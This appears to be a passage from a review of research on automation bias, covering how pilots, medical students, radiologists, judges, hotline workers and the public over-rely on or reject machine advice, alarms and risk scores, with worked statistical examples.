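Beliefs about the aid still mattered to some extent. Among the 39 people with usable data, the more often people thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made (correlations of −0.35 and −0.44). Skitka's text gives the opposite interpretation, that people who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the questionnaire had asked how often the aid failed. People who agreed that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, particularly commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Participants answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been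 describing what they had just done rather than an attitude that caused it.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared people flying alone with pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as individuals did. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which may partly explain why pairs did no better, although real co-pilots have other work too. Only a briefing on omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed.

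Students in a simulation of only some flying tasks may not behave as professional pilots would. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, therefore tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available.

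The pilots acted on the message alone, although their answers to a questionnaire afterwards showed they knew that it was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. A pilot could defend the shutdown on the grounds that shutting down a healthy engine is usually a smaller mistake than ignoring a real fire, but these pilots did not make that argument.

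### Prescriptions, mammograms and diagnoses

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 students in the last two years of medical school. In each of nine cases, the students entered a patient's list of medicines into a simulated prescribing system. One medicine on each list was unsafe for that patient. In three cases the system gave no alerts, and in three it warned about the unsafe medicine. In the other three it gave no alert for the unsafe medicine but warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check the system's built-in drug reference.

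| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented more errors than missing alerts caused. On these figures, a system could fail to flag up to about 59% of unsafe prescriptions and students would still overlook fewer of them than with no system. This assumes that students would keep behaving the same way, and it ignores the harm from false warnings, which led most students to withhold a medicine the patient needed.

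Nearly half the students missed the unsafe medicine when they had no alerts, so the system accounts for 28.7 percentage points of the 77.8% error rate. Without the no-alert column, a reader could attribute the whole rate to the system.

Radiologists, by contrast, often cannot look up the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

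| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. A hospital that audited its radiologists only on cases the software got right would not detect that some of them were far easier to mislead than others.

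The table compares results under good and bad advice but does not show how people did without advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, 20 points of their 60-point drop would come from losing the help of a correct suggestion, and the other 40 from being misled by a wrong one. The published comparison cannot separate these two effects.

According to Sánchez, Taib and colleagues (2026) had ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts while tracking their eye movements. On cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The sample was small, and the test set had far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, but each reader's results with the AI were compared with their own unaided results.

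Language models give doctors a diagnosis and reasons for it rather than a mark on an image. Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting a language model. They randomly assigned each physician to either the model's unmodified suggestions or a version with serious errors planted in three of the cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those assigned to the version with errors reasoned less accurately. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that it didn't make physicians immune to the errors.

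The Qazi trial also lacked a group without a model, which leaves the same ambiguity as in the mammogram experiment. An earlier experiment with 223 health professionals comes closer to resolving it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline. It also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but this figure must refer to odds unless fewer than one in ten decisions were accurate at baseline.

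### Simulated drone strikes

In most of these experiments, people could check the aid against something, even if it was only their own reading of an image in front of them. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, deliberately removed that check. Participants saw eight aerial images in a row, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies and say how confident they were.

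A robot then agreed or disagreed with each participant's answer. It had told participants that it could process images but might make mistakes, and it disagreed in half of the 12 trials, regardless of whether the person was right. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

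In the first experiment, 135 people worked with either a life-sized robot or a projection of it. The second experiment involved 423 people online and three virtual robots: one that looked humanlike, one that was a talking machine with a camera, and one that gave its verdicts as text.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
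| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's verdict | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference to how often people changed their answers. They did so 65.1% of the time with the text-only machine and 67.9% of the time with the humanlike robot. A physical robot had no more influence than a projected one.

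Judged by results, this was over-reliance, because participants in experiment 1 would have done better by ignoring the robot. When it disagreed with a participant, it was right only if the participant had been wrong, which was the case about 28% of the time.

Holbrook and colleagues go further and conclude that people have a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI. They write that participants might have noticed the robot was faulty, since it had told them it could be wrong and then disagreed with them half the time. But nobody told participants whether their answers were correct, and six disagreements in 12 trials were not enough to tell a competent robot from one that was guessing. Suppose that someone who is right 65% of the time works with a robot that is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 100 trials, on average, only the robot is right in 28 and only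 the person in 13, so they disagree 41 times. In 12 trials they would disagree about five times on average, and six or more times in over a third of cases.

By the same arithmetic, the competent robot would be right in 28 of the 41 disagreements (68%), so a participant who believed the robot was competent should usually switch to its answer. In experiment 2, participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their belief was false, but the experimenters had made the robot seem expert and given participants no evidence that it wasn't.

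People also seem to have used what little information they had. In experiment 1, those who kept their answer after a disagreement had been 66% confident in it, compared with 49% for those who switched. In both experiments, people were less likely to switch when their first answer was right. Holbrook and colleagues found that those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often, which they take as evidence that people were responding to its competence and not just conforming. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, so someone who had deferred to the robot 12 times may have rated it as intelligent to justify doing so.

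The drone experiments show that people readily believe a machine is competent when it is presented that way, and that their own judgments can become much less accurate when this belief is unfounded. They do not show that people cling to a machine against evidence. The studies of Skitka's students and of the pilots with the false fire warning are better evidence of that, because those participants had reliable instruments that contradicted the aid. The drone experiments also do not show whether it mattered that the adviser was a machine, because no participant received the same random advice from a human partner. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

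### When people reject a machine's advice

Other experimenters have found the opposite behaviour. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out were less likely to choose the model, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence faster in the model than in a person who made the same mistake.

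This is under-reliance, which in its complete form cost ten right answers in 100 in the earlier worked example.

The design differs from the drone experiments in two ways. Participants saw outcomes, so they knew that the model had erred. They also had to choose one forecaster for the whole series, so they could not use the model for some cases and a person for others. Someone who rejects a model under that rule might still accept most of its advice case by case. People also do not always abandon a machine they have seen fail. The volunteers who followed the guide robot in 2016 had watched it get lost, and Skitka's students believed that their aid gave wrong instructions almost one time in five.

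In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people numerical advice, such as an estimate of a song's popularity, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. People moved their own estimates further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own judgement instead of another person's. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

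Logg and colleagues' lay participants therefore deferred somewhat more to advice because it came from a machine, but two experiments with professionals or trainees found no such difference. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

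*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports the other experiment, which involved 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The researchers asked the cadets how they would divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Afterwards, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (48.8%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (47.6%) changed their answer.

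Cadets in the robot group often denied that the robot had any moral authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. No cadet with a human adviser questioned that person's capacity for moral reasoning. As a group, however, the cadets were swayed as much by a robot's advice as by a person's, so the comments alone would give a misleading impression of algorithm aversion. As in the robot experiments described earlier, people's statements about trust did not predict their behavior.

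With so few cadets, the true difference between the groups could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The dilemma also has no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the cadets who changed their minds relied on the adviser too much. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

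Physicians also sometimes fail to benefit from a machine that outperforms them. Goh and colleagues (2024), whose trial Sánchez reviews, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians would have scored far higher by deferring to GPT-4. The researchers did not measure why they gained so little. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is now an old model, but physicians using a stronger one would still have to recognise when its answer was better than theirs.

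In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tried to study aversion and over-reliance together. They gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security scenario, with advice from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If this pattern is general, a short introduction to AI could move some people from refusing its advice to accepting too much of it. But the researchers compared people with different backgrounds, so they did not test what happens when someone learns more.

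### Pooled estimates

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields in *Automation bias: a systematic review*. They pooled a small set of clinical experiments and estimated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%) compared with having no aid. At that rate, clinicians who would get 40 cases in 100 wrong without an aid would get about 50 wrong with wrong advice.

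The relative increase in errors is a poor measure of how strongly people rely on an aid, because it depends on how hard the task is without one. In Skitka's simulation, the share of events people missed rose from 3% to 41%, almost fourteenfold. In the prescribing experiment, omission errors rose from 49.1% to 77.8%, or by 58%. The first aid looks far more harmful, mostly because the students without it missed so few events.

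A better comparison looks only at the cases that people would have gotten right alone. Dividing the success rate with a failing aid by the unaided success rate gives the largest share of those cases that people could still have gotten right with the aid. They got at least the remaining share wrong because they had the aid.

| What the aid did wrong | Right without the aid | Right with the failing aid | Smallest possible share lost |
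|---|---|---|---|
| Did not announce a flight event (Skitka) | 97% | 59% | 39% |
| Missed a cancer (Taib and colleagues) | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Missed an unsafe medicine (Lyell and colleagues) | 51% | 22% | 56% |
| Warned against a safe medicine (Lyell and colleagues) | 93% | 36% | 61% |

On this measure, the prescribing students depended on their aid more than the flight students did, the reverse of the ranking by relative risk. The figures are minimums because some people may have caught errors with the aid that they would have missed without it. The cancer figure is rougher than the others because it comes from medians. Still, four comparisons from three quite different tasks put the loss at roughly 40% to 60%. In terms of the earlier worked example, people overrode no more than about 40% to 60% of the machine errors they could have caught.

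The mammogram and drone experiments cannot go in the table. Dratsch and colleagues collected no mammogram readings made without the aid, and the accuracy figure for the drone experiments covers disagreements with the robot, which was sometimes right.

A later meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was stronger, but the combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was stronger. These results do not measure automation bias, because a person can worsen a good system's results by rejecting its correct answers as well as by accepting its wrong ones. They suggest that people are better at sorting good advice from bad when they are more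 capable than the AI. That fits the GPT-4 trial, where the model alone far outscored the physicians using it.

### Conditions that change the result

People should defer more when they cannot easily verify the advice, and according to the medical education review, clinicians do. But making a check easy does not ensure that anyone performs it or learns from it. Skitka's participants could check the instructions by glancing at a gauge, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still accepted the wrong advice, which researchers have called "looking but not seeing".

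In the drone experiments, people who felt unsure were more likely to change their answers. This is sensible if confidence tracks accuracy, but theirs did so only loosely. Many people who had been right changed their answer, and bad advice can harm people who have judged a case correctly but feel unsure.

**Expertise.** Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases, provides similar evidence. Its odds ratio of 0.09 for training level suggests strong protection, but with only about 20 residents, the size of the effect is uncertain. Experts are still vulnerable. Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and nearly all the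 airline pilots shut down the engine. Expertise can also reduce reliance on good advice, as it did among Logg and colleagues' forecasters, and rejecting more advice of every kind does not make an expert better at telling good advice from bad.

**Feedback.** These experiments differ most sharply in whether participants learned how the advice turned out. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model's errors and many abandoned it, while those in the drone experiments never found out that the robot's advice was random. Workplaces differ in the same way. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the model was right, but a radiologist may not learn for a year or more that the software missed a tumour. If feedback explains the difference, people would be more likely to over-rely on a system when they don't learn the outcomes, and to reject it when they often see it fail. None of these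 studies ran the same task with and without feedback while holding everything else constant, so this explanation is an inference from experiments that also differ in other ways.

**Workload.** The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment had only one task and still made both kinds of error, which counts against what the paper describes as the prevailing view, that automation bias appears only when people are juggling several tasks. Longer and more complicated cases made no significant difference, and neither did interrupting students with a dose calculation. However, Goddard and colleagues list workload and time pressure among the factors that influence automation bias, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that it is more common when people have to decide quickly. These findings are compatible, since the prescribing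 students had no deadline and an interruption does not shorten the time someone has to think. In Skitka's simulation, the aid did not free up attention, as people who had it tracked the target no better than those without it and found the session just as difficult.

**How often the aid fails.** Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events. The suggestions to radiologists were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and in the prescribing experiment, half of the cases with alerts had wrong ones. A real product that failed this often would not stay in use for long in a clinic or a cockpit. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so the experiments may understate how often people would miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases. But following a system that fails so rarely is nearly always right. Outside the laboratory, people could therefore miss a much larger share of errors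 even though far fewer people are harmed.

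## Alarms and decision aids observed in daily use

In daily use, unlike in a laboratory, researchers don't plant the errors, and people have other concerns, such as finishing a job or finding a child. People often stay where they are when a fire alarm sounds, and clinicians often disregard drug warnings, which suggests that people don't follow machines by default. It is harder to establish whether they are wrong, because records of daily use seldom include the correct answer.

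### How long people wait after a fire alarm

A fire alarm signals everyone to leave. Researchers measure how long people take to start moving towards an exit after the alarm or another first sign of trouble. *A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations*, by Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues, compiles these times for 13,591 people in 103 drills and nine real fires. The table gives the averages for offices, apartments and high-rise hotels.

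| Situation | Average delay before leaving, by building or group |
|---|---|
| Office drills, alarm working | 0.5 to 2.7 minutes |
| Apartment drills, alarm working | 1.5 to 3.3 minutes |
| Apartment drills, alarm working poorly | 8.3 and 10.2 minutes |
| Apartment fires in the early morning, with an alarm | 10.7 and 13.2 minutes |
| Office fire in Australia, no alarm | 5.4 minutes |
| World Trade Center bombing, 1993, no alarm | 11.3 and 28.4 minutes |
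| High-rise hotel fires, no alarm | 21.1 and 73.6 minutes |

*The Variation of Pre-movement Time in Building Evacuation* (2019) describes what 2,486 people did between the alarm and starting to leave, based on videos of 40 unannounced evacuations. The alarm was the only sign that anything was wrong. Average delays ranged from 30 seconds in cinemas with a siren to 75 seconds in university classrooms. Students kept working, and restaurant customers seemed unwilling to abandon food they had paid for. Some people got ready to go, saw that nobody else was moving and sat down again. One student looked into the corridor, found no sign of fire and went back to the classroom. A few cinema-goers covered their ears instead of leaving. The researchers estimated a time for some of the people who never left and excluded others, so the true delays were probably somewhat longer.

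People at home have more to do before they leave. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Evacuation* reports that residents of mid-rise buildings took between 2.5 and 5.3 minutes to start leaving. They got dressed, gathered valuables, found children and pets, and looked into the corridor or out of the window. Only looking around is a way to check whether the alarm is real, and people doing the other things may fully believe it. Still, checking seems to be common. Farid Wajdi Akashah, a fire-safety specialist at the University of Malaya, says in The Star's *The alarms that cried wolf* (2026) that most people look for confirmation before leaving, for instance by checking the corridor.

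People evidently still depend on alarms to tell them that something may be wrong, even if they want more evidence before they act. The best comparison in the database comes from four Canadian apartment buildings that the same researchers studied. In the two buildings where the alarm worked well, residents took about three minutes on average to start leaving, compared with about nine minutes in the two where it worked poorly.

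People decide whether to act on a fire alarm partly by watching others. In the laboratory experiment in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, 26 of 50 people left after the alarm if they were alone, 38 of 50 if a companion left, and 9 of 50 if the companion stayed. *Occupant Behavior in a High-rise Office Building Fire* (Kuligowski and Hoskins, 2010) found that delays in a real fire depended mainly on what people did before leaving and on which floor they were on. The floor most likely mattered because people on different floors received different information.

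These delays seem to conflict with the evacuation experiments, in which nearly everyone followed a guide robot. People may accept a machine's directions more quickly than its warning of an emergency. Responding to an alarm means stopping what one is doing, whereas the robot directed people who had already heard an alarm and, in the 2016 study, seen smoke. The two sets of studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

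### The 1993 World Trade Center bombing

On 26 February 1993 a bomb exploded in the garage beneath the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people and sending smoke up the towers. Wagner's review of robot-guided evacuation states that people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began.

The timeline from NIST, the American standards agency that later investigated the towers' collapse, contradicts this. The bomb went off at 12:18 p.m., and by about 4 p.m. everyone had left the tenant floors. Those who remained were trapped in lifts, and rescuers freed the last of them at about 8 p.m.

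One figure in the evacuation database may be wrong. In one of its two groups from the bombing, delays averaged 11.3 minutes, with a published standard deviation of 58.5 minutes. With an average that low, the standard deviation can be that large only if at least one person waited more than five hours.

The explosion disabled the emergency communication system, and Lovreglio and colleagues list the incident as having no alarm, so the six-hour claim, even if true, is not evidence that people ignore alarms. Anyone who stayed because the alarm was silent made an omission error by relying too much on the building's warning system. Others had practical reasons to hesitate. Smoke filled the stairwells, and at one point visibility on the 44th floor of one tower was about 30 centimetres. People on the upper floors needed 1.5 to 3 hours to get out. According to NIST, many people still started to leave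 early without instructions.

*Human Behavior In The World Trade Center Evacuation* (Fahy and Proulx, 1997) summarises the main survey of what people did, which received just over 400 replies from about 1,600 members of the buildings' fire safety team. About three quarters did not reply, and those who did may have known more about evacuating than ordinary office workers.

People may also stay to avoid losing wages. When a bomb threat led to an evacuation of both towers in 1977, many people were reluctant to go because they had lost wages for leaving during previous incidents. Their reluctance is therefore weak evidence of whether they believed the warning.

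### The false missile alert in Hawaii

In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a text message saying that a ballistic missile was on its way, that they should seek immediate shelter, and that this was not a drill. The authorities took 38 minutes to send a text saying the alert was false.

DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, asked residents what they had done. Most did not seek shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They looked for more information about the attack, checked news outlets and social media, and watched what other people were doing. Disaster researchers call this "social milling". The Associated Press (2018) reported that a separate group at the University of Delaware also found that more people than expected had looked for confirmation elsewhere.

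The respondents in the first study were volunteers recruited through social media and email. Heavy social media users are more likely to see such an invitation and to check an alert there, so the study may exaggerate how common checking was. Failure to take shelter is also poor evidence of disbelief, because many people told the Delaware researchers that they did not know where the shelters were, or whether there were any.

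The missile alert was false, so people who checked it avoided over-reliance. In a real attack, checking first might have put them in serious danger, because they would have had only minutes to find cover. Whether checking is a good habit depends on how often such alerts are false, how long the check takes and how much harm the delay could cause.

DeYoung says research on disasters generally finds that one false alert does not make people ignore the next, although her respondents expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than future missile warnings. Hospital staff face a different problem because their warnings may go off many times a day.

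### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose dangerous events occur in 1% of cases, and a detector catches 95% of them but also sounds in 5% of the cases in which nothing is wrong. Of 10,000 cases, 100 would involve a dangerous event and 9,900 would not.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Event (100 cases) | 95 | 5 |
| No event (9,900 cases) | 495 | 9,405 |

The detector sounds 590 times, and 95 of those alarms, or about 16%, are real. It detects 95% of events and sounds for only 5% of non-events, but non-events are so much more common that false alarms outnumber real ones by more than five to one. If events were ten times rarer, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. At the original event rate, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of real alarms from 16% to 49%.

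When the detector is silent, it is right in 9,405 of 9,410 cases, or 99.95%, so a well-calibrated person should rely almost completely on its silence while doubting most of its alarms. A question such as "how much do you trust this detector?" cannot measure both judgements.

The example also shows why people look into the corridor before leaving. If they can make an independent check that is as accurate as the detector, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones. This raises the chance that an alarm is real from 16% before the check to 78% once confirmed. However, people will dismiss about five real events, and the delay may do harm in the other 90.

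Ignoring alarms does not help people pick out the false ones if they have no way to check. Someone who learns that one alarm in six is real, and therefore responds to one in six at random, will catch only about 16 of the 95 events. Responding to every alarm is better whenever missing an event does more than about five times as much harm as a needless response (495 ÷ 95 ≈ 5.2). A person who dismisses a smoke alarm because it is usually false may therefore be making a bad decision, even if they are right about the probability.

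Real warning systems can do worse than this. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, against the records of 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they studied, the system flagged 18% of the stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. It also missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Their figures imply that sepsis occurred in 5.4% of the stays the system did not flag, against 6.6% of all stays, so clinicians could take almost no reassurance from the absence of an alert and would have lost little by largely ignoring the system.

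### Drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, dangerous combinations and unsuitable doses. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. These figures are hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to do what machines recommend.

Many of the warnings that clinicians override are of no use. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers judged a sample of the overrides and classed 53% as appropriate. If that sample was typical, clinicians rightly overrode about 28 of every 100 alerts, wrongly overrode about 25 and accepted 47.

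The averages conceal large differences between kinds of alert:

| Alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at nearly the same rate. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, perhaps because many recorded allergies are mild or out of date, but usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only its override rate could not distinguish a nuisance from a serious safety problem.

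Reviewers judged the overrides from patients' records. A doctor may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down, and an override that broke a guideline may have done no harm. The study also measures under-reliance much better than over-reliance, because it did not judge the 47 alerts in 100 that clinicians accepted. Some of those may have led a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needed, as happened in the prescribing experiment.

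Alert fatigue could explain why clinicians overrode so many useful kidney alerts. The best-known test of this, *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017), examined how primary-care clinicians responded to drug alerts and care reminders. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

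These results fit alert fatigue, but sound judgement could also explain part of the pattern. A reminder appearing for the fifth time may concern something the clinician has already considered and ruled out. Patients who trigger many reminders also tend to have several illnesses, and a clinician with 15 minutes may sensibly deal with the most urgent one. Ancker and colleagues found no gradual decline in response to newly introduced alerts, which counts against the idea that people respond less to a warning simply because time has passed. The number and repetitiveness of alerts seem to matter more than how long a clinician has worked with them.

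The evidence suggests that warnings compete for clinicians' attention. If so, adding a fairly useful alert can make clinicians less likely to respond to a vital one, and a trial of the new alert alone would miss this harm.

### Risk scores in courts

Unlike alarms, which interrupt people, risk scores inform decisions that people have to make anyway. In many American courts, judges receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial.

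In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider pretrial risk scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. These changes faded as judges went back to their earlier habits.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether judges are right to depart from an algorithm's score. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. The records contain outcomes only for released defendants, and judges presumably released them because they seemed safer.

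Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a partial way around this. Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release far more people than others. Outcomes for the defendants whom lenient judges release therefore suggest what would have happened if stricter judges had released similar people instead of detaining them. By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

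So a court could improve its decisions by discouraging most judges from overriding the score, but it would lose the contribution of the few who override it well. Average results for a group can hide users who should remain free to override the system.

Results were less favourable to the algorithm in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following it mechanically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. The two studies differ in their algorithms, courts and statistical methods, so neither shows how good judges' overrides are in general.

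Judges may also depart from a risk score because they have goals other than preventing crime. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges also received risk scores. Judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less culpable. A researcher who counted only reoffending would class this leniency as under-reliance on the score, though a judge might consider it just.

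### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a natural experiment. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. The worker sees a score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculates from public records about the family. For some calls, the fault made the system miscalculate the inputs and display the wrong score.

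De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow a score that misrepresented the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

The workers could do this because they heard the caller's account, which the model did not use, and could look at the family's records themselves. In the simulated drone strikes, by contrast, the experimenters had removed every means of checking the robot's advice.

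The pattern alone does not prove that workers noticed the errors. A worker who never looks at the score but judges calls well will tend to agree with the correct scores and disagree with the wrong ones, and so will appear to be overriding the tool's errors. The same problem affects any study that treats agreement as deference. De-Arteaga and colleagues can rule out the possibility that no worker used the scores, because they also found that decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so workers as a group were using the scores but not following them blindly.

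As the earlier worked example showed, overriding wrong scores more often than correct ones does not guarantee that the overrides did more good than harm. A "correct" score here is the one the model should have displayed, and it may still have predicted poorly what would happen to the child.

Overrides at the hotline also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the county's investigation rates for calls about Black and white children, compared with 9% when workers made the decisions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much of the gap reflected real differences in risk, which can't be determined from the records.

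### Computer readings in routine diagnosis

Researchers can sometimes establish the right answer afterwards by having specialists re-examine the same test. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that did this with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

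The clinicians therefore caught about three quarters of the errors, while people in the laboratory experiments caught no more than about 40% to 60% of those they could have caught. Clinicians can read the tracing themselves, examine the patient and order another test, and they may have learned that the computer often gets this diagnosis wrong. The figure does not count correct diagnoses that clinicians rejected, so they may just have been sceptical of the computer in general.

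The largest records come from breast cancer screening. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined an older generation of software that marked suspicious areas on the image. Across all radiologists, the software did not improve accuracy. Among the 107 who read some mammograms with the software and some without, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it.

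This result suggests over-reliance, since radiologists may pay less attention to areas that the software leaves unmarked, but it does not establish that the software made them miss cancers. The same radiologist might have used the software at one clinic and not at another, where the patients and equipment were different. The estimate is also imprecise.

Newer systems have done better. The Swedish MASAI trial, reported by Hernström and colleagues in 2025, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with the AI. Later results showed that women in the AI group were no more likely to be diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. They would have been if AI had made radiologists miss many cancers they would otherwise have found.

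However, the trial tested a whole procedure, in which the AI also determined whether one or two radiologists would read each image. The overall result can be good even if people sometimes over-rely on the system, as with the aid in Skitka's flight simulator.

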